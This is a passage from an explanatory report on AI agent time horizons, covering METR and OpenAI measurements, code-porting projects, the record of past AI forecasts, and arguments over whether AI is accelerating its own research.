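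The objection about impossible tasks is much more damaging. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that can't be done, but researchers will sometimes ask for something that can't work because the idea is wrong or the data doesn't exist. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. On a curve as steep as METR's for GPT-5, this higher requirement makes the 80% horizon less than a fifth as long. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

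Impossible tasks would also help explain why the 80% horizon barely grew. As agents improve, they complete more of the possible tasks, but the impossible ones still limit their overall success rate, and a horizon set close to that limit responds least to improvement. The 50% horizon is affected much less. With 15% of tasks impossible, an agent needs 59% success on the rest to reach 50% overall, which shortens that horizon by about a third.

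The two samples also differ in how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to the project. In its original study, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. OpenAI's post refers only to the estimated time "a human" would take. If the classifier's estimates are for an OpenAI researcher, a task it lists at one hour might count as five hours or more by METR's measure.

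Together these differences could explain almost the whole 33-fold gap, since a factor of 5 for how time is measured and 5.6 for impossible tasks multiply to 28. They could also explain very little of it, if the time estimates assume a newcomer and few of the tasks are impossible. The published data aren't enough to tell how much they explain, so the 33-fold ratio doesn't measure how much harder messiness makes a task.

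A ratio of horizons also overstates the difference in performance. With the October curve, an agent would succeed on about 29% of nine-hour tasks at OpenAI, compared with 80% on the benchmark. If OpenAI's tasks also have the flat stretch below 30 minutes that *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found in METR's, going from 16 minutes to 30 takes very little extra ability, and the remaining gap, from 30 minutes to nine hours, is about 18-fold.

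Naam has better evidence about how well agents do real work than about how fast they are improving at it. A manager who reads that agents have an 80% horizon of nine hours and gives them nine-hour jobs will usually be disappointed, whatever the reason. But the claim that agents are improving much more slowly on real work rests on four months of data, OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October, and 80% is the success rate that impossible tasks distort most.

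A constant error in OpenAI's estimates of human time would not affect the growth rate, as in ErnestScribbler's check of METR's data, but a change in the tasks researchers delegate would, and OpenAI's mix of delegated tasks did change. A fairer test would give successive models the same sample of real requests, including those that turned out to be impossible, and have people judge the results.

### Large projects with an exact specification

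Some very large jobs have gone much better than OpenAI's internal figures would suggest. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with a team supporting him. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

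These projects are not evidence of a one-year horizon for requests like the owner's, because a port, which moves a program to another language, starts from a program that already defines the behavior. An engineer who needs to know what the software should do when a file is missing can run the old version and see. An agent can also check its work by giving both versions the same input and treating any difference in the output as a fault to fix.

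Ports are also easy to divide. An agent can translate one part, compare it with the original and move on, and several agents can work on different parts at once. This makes a port closer to Cotra's bundle of shorter tasks than to a single year-long task.

Even an old program isn't a perfect specification. It contains mistakes, and somebody has to decide whether the new version should reproduce them, since users may rely on a few. It may also have quirks that come from the old language and that nobody wants in the new version. But a client's first request leaves many more decisions open.

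If the small-firm owner already had a reminder program in an outdated language, an agent could probably port it in minutes. It could copy the old program's definition of "late", including how it treats half-paid invoices and customers in Auckland. However, she is asking for a new program. It would be far shorter than Bun, but an agent would have nothing to check it against until she had looked at some of the emails and said which ones she would have sent.

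## Forecasting the next years, and how earlier forecasts fared

An agent that can't write the owner's reminder program today might be able to in two years. People have been publishing forecasts like this, with specific dates, for long enough that we can check some of them. Most of the wrong ones expected AI to take longer than it did.

### What researchers expected in 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers from two leading machine-learning conferences in May and June 2016. Of the 1,634 invited, 352 replied. The respondents forecast when AI would write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code" for simple algorithms like quicksort, a standard way to sort a list. The median forecast was 8.2 years, or the summer of 2024. They also answered questions about games. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* gives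 the full wording of the questions, which matters for judging the outcomes.

| Task | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New levels of Angry Birds, better than the best players | 2019 | Late: people still played better in 2022 |
| Poker, well enough to win the World Series | early 2020 | 2019, when the program Pluribus beat leading professionals |
| StarCraft 2, beating the best players half the time from video of the screen | 2022 | Nearly met in 2019, when DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players |
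| Simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021, with OpenAI's Codex |
| All Atari games, better than professional testers | 2025 | 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark on 57 games |
| Go, beating the best players after only as much practice as they have had | 2034 | Not due yet |

The Python milestone came about three years early and the Atari one about five, but only if we read the questions generously. Pluribus never entered the World Series, and AlphaStar received data directly from the game instead of watching the screen. The Python question assumed the system would get only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort sorting lists. Codex trained on a huge amount of public code, which must have included many copies of quicksort, so it didn't have to work out the method. Its 28.8% score on HumanEval, whose problems were specially written, is better evidence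 that it met the spirit of the forecast.

These researchers did not expect AI to take much longer to write code than to play games. Their forecast date for simple Python code fell between those for StarCraft and Atari, and AI reached or nearly reached all three milestones between 2019 and 2021.

Respondents disagreed widely around the medians. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the range of answers to some of the 2016 questions. Among 26 researchers who considered human-level translation, the most optimistic gave it even odds within 2 years and the most pessimistic within 40. Wording also changed the answers. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but when Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the answer was 122 years. For the job of AI researcher, the median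 was between 80 and 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied. Ten years later, Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, which falls short of full automation but makes a forecast of a century look much too long.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In mid-January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon any AI model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then led with about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra chose a higher median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours, because growth might have sped up.

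Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, so half of the expected growth, counted in doublings, had already happened. On 5 March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

In November, METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the January median was too low by 0.7 doublings, and the March guess was too high by at least 1.3 doublings. The original forecast was closer, although its author had abandoned it after seven weeks. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed its tasks by then and relied mostly on estimates of how long they take humans. But it shows the danger of changing a forecast by a factor of four because of one model, especially one whose horizon could have been anything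 from 5 to 66 hours.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, though their forecasts were quite accurate if what they promised in six months was allowed 6 to 18. Even Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

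At least one prominent forecast predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own scenario, *AI 2027*. A July update raised this to about 75%, a pace at which a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months.

People who extended older trends usually underestimated progress, while those who expected a sharp acceleration overestimated it by a smaller margin. This record covers a period when progress sped up, so it favors people who tend to forecast fast progress. We can't use it to judge how accurate they would be if progress slowed.

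### Choosing a curve

Extrapolating a trend requires choosing a curve, and several curves can fit the same past data. METR chose an exponential because a straight line and a hyperbola fitted its time horizons much worse. It also preferred the exponential to an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But S-curves look exponential early on, so tiny differences in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously.

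Two S-curves can have the same early growth but different ceilings, such as 100 hours and 10,000 hours. When a pure exponential with that early growth reaches 5 hours, the S-curves are at 4.8 and 5.0 hours. This 5% difference is too small to detect, because rerunning the test with new software can change a model's measured horizon by a third. When the exponential reaches 50 hours, the S-curves are at 33 and almost 50 hours, and the lower ceiling begins to show.

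A curve that fits the past best may still predict badly, so Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested eight curves on data they had not seen:

1. Fit each curve to the results available at some past date.
2. Use it to predict the results of the following months, with six months as the main test.
3. Add the next result to the data and repeat.

Epoch AI compared possible trends on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. On the first three, a single steady trend predicted less accurately than two separate lines, one for models trained to reason before answering and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise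 growth rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, a setup developers have not focused on in training. Only about a year of earlier data was available, so the test could easily have missed a change. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be limited to work that computers can check easily, because the other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics.

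In theory, if AI comes to match people on tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite. Exponential growth gives a finite horizon at every date, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

The conclusion holds for a horizon that measures the longest task on which AI does at least as well as people, but not for METR's, which uses a fixed success rate. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so an AI that performed exactly like them would always have a 50% horizon of an hour and a half.

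METR's horizon could still rise sharply if long tasks stopped being so much harder than short ones. METR calculates the horizon as 2^(α/β) minutes, where β is the penalty for each doubling of task length. Halving β squares the number of minutes. For GPT-5, that would turn 137 minutes into about 18,800, or 313 hours, with no gain on one-minute tasks. Better record-keeping or recovery from errors could have a similar effect. There's no sign of it yet in the published horizons, which have doubled at a fairly regular pace.

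### From a 16-hour horizon to a working month

In May 2026, METR published a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. Going from 16 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. That is 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest update, and 24 months if it doubles every seven, as METR first reported. The projected dates are therefore May 2027 and May 2028.

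The table also includes both ends of METR's interval for that model and a doubling time of 129 days, which Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) obtained in *The Customer Is the Builder* by fitting the trend since 2023.

| Horizon in May 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 129 days | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 15 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| 16 hours | 12 months | 14 months | 24 months |
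| 55 hours | 6 months | 7 months | 11 months |

Uncertainty about the model's starting point matters even more than uncertainty about the pace. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour working week fits the fast column better. Growing from 16 hours to 40 would take under five months at the fast pace, reaching 40 at the end of September 2026, and over nine months at the slow pace.

These dates are for a 50% success rate on clearly specified tasks. If METR's usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons holds, models would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks 7 to 9 months later at the fast pace and 14 to 18 months later at the slow one. Reaching that rate on messy work would presumably take longer.

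The shape of the curve matters little over one year but a great deal over three. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon would then reach a working month after about 11 months, compared with 12 under steady doubling. After 36 months, it would have passed every finite length, while steady doubling would have brought it to about 16,000 hours, or eight working years. A forecast for late 2027 can therefore rely on the measured pace, but one for 2029 needs some explanation of what is causing the growth.

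### What drives the trend

More training compute, long the standard explanation for progress, can't be the main reason for recent gains. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that these gains have come mostly from algorithmic progress. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Fogelson and colleagues likewise calculated that compute would have had to grow implausibly fast to explain METR's trend on its own.

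Compute still matters, and its cost could limit its growth. If the cost of the largest training run tripled every year, a $1 billion run would become a $243 billion run in five years. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect the leading developers' training compute and staff to grow more slowly.

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year because of these improvements. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten across sources, so the sixfold figure is very uncertain.

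Algorithmic progress could slow because researchers find the easy improvements first. Removing duplicated text from the training data, for example, helps only once, as does correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggests that some algorithms may work only at larger scale. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow the discovery of algorithms.

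Reinforcement learning is the most likely explanation for the faster pace since 2024. The break in the trend that Epoch AI found coincides with the first reasoning models, though developers also began to give models more compute for each answer at about the same time. Part of this gain cannot be repeated. A developer who spends 1% of a training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that share 50-fold without a bigger budget, but one who already spends half can only double it. The supply of problems with reliable checkers also limits further gains.

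Todd suspected that the jump of early 2026 came from a different kind of one-time gain. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he pointed out that Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times larger. A sudden increase in size makes new abilities arrive sooner, but no company can keep making such increases every few months. He thought it unlikely at the time that AI was speeding up its own development, but by November there was much better evidence that it was.

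### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. The measurement published in their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is how fast Anthropic's models gain points on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of calculating it gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be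 surprising.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

METR's judgment deserves real weight, because it had no obvious reason to exaggerate and had far better access than any other outsider. But the 80% is still a guess, and readers can't check most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

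METR's time horizons don't clearly show the same acceleration. If ability grew nearly twice as fast, the horizons' doubling time should have fallen by nearly half, from the 89 days METR estimated in January for models since 2024 to about 47 days. In November, METR's estimate was about 110 days. However, the horizons cover many developers' models and the tasks changed between updates, while the Anthropic data also include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

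### The case for continued acceleration

Cotra (2026) makes the strongest argument that AI will speed up its own development even more, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra reasons that doubling overall progress requires a much bigger increase in what researchers get done.

Suppose that AI used to progress by three units a year, one from training compute and two from better algorithms. If progress doubles to six units while compute grows as before, algorithms have to supply five, or 2.5 times their earlier contribution. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labor and computing for experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Making that pace 2.5 times as fast with no extra computing for experiments would then take about six times as much labor (2.5²).

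Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the current figure may be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. A tenfold gain here is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, rather than ten assistants.

If researchers are already working that much faster, better models could speed them up again and bring the next models sooner. Cotra says a naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, emphasizes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period.

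Other evidence for a large gain is weaker. Anthropic reported that it merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

### The case for a slowdown

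Cotra's step from a 2.5-fold gain to a sixfold one assumes that computing for experiments kept to its old path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had every reason to expand it. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so each extra chip becomes more valuable. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

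(labor)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45.

If both inputs rise 2.5-fold, progress does too, without a sixfold gain in labor. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments also use compute. The acceleration would also be harder to sustain, since Anthropic would have to keep buying chips at the faster rate.

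Davidson takes a middle position. The twofold acceleration rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck view, in which extra research labor achieves almost nothing without extra compute. A shortage of compute might still begin to slow progress later, and Davidson always considered this version the most plausible. He now expects AI to automate its own research sooner than he used to, but thinks that a self-sustaining acceleration "could go either way".

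Tadepalli's October paper asks what such an acceleration would require if compute and human staff stayed fixed. AI can improve in capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of compute. More capability without more efficiency spreads the same chips over more tasks. More efficiency without more capability leaves humans as the bottleneck on the remaining tasks. The returns to efficiency and capability are

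r_E = λη/β and r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β).

Here η is how fast efficiency rises as AI technology advances, μ is how fast the share of human-only tasks shrinks, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The parameter λ is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work, and σ is higher when progress on one task can make up for a lack of it on another. Progress accelerates by itself only if both returns are above one. Otherwise each round of progress contributes less than the next round requires, and growth slows but doesn't stop.

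Tadepalli estimates r_C at 3.45 and r_E at 1.07, with a 95% interval for r_E from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, progress took off in 49% of cases. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments, so it probably overstates the chance of a takeoff.

People could also decide to slow AI development. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". At the time, METR was inside Anthropic, measuring an increase in that pace.

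The arguments for a slowdown are mostly about 2028 and later, when chips and easy ideas may run short, whereas Cotra's loop should show up during 2027. From a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months would reach a working month around the end of June 2027, and doubling every seven months would reach it in early 2028. A month-long horizon by spring 2027 would be strong evidence for Cotra, provided METR has tasks that long by then and knows how long people take to do them.
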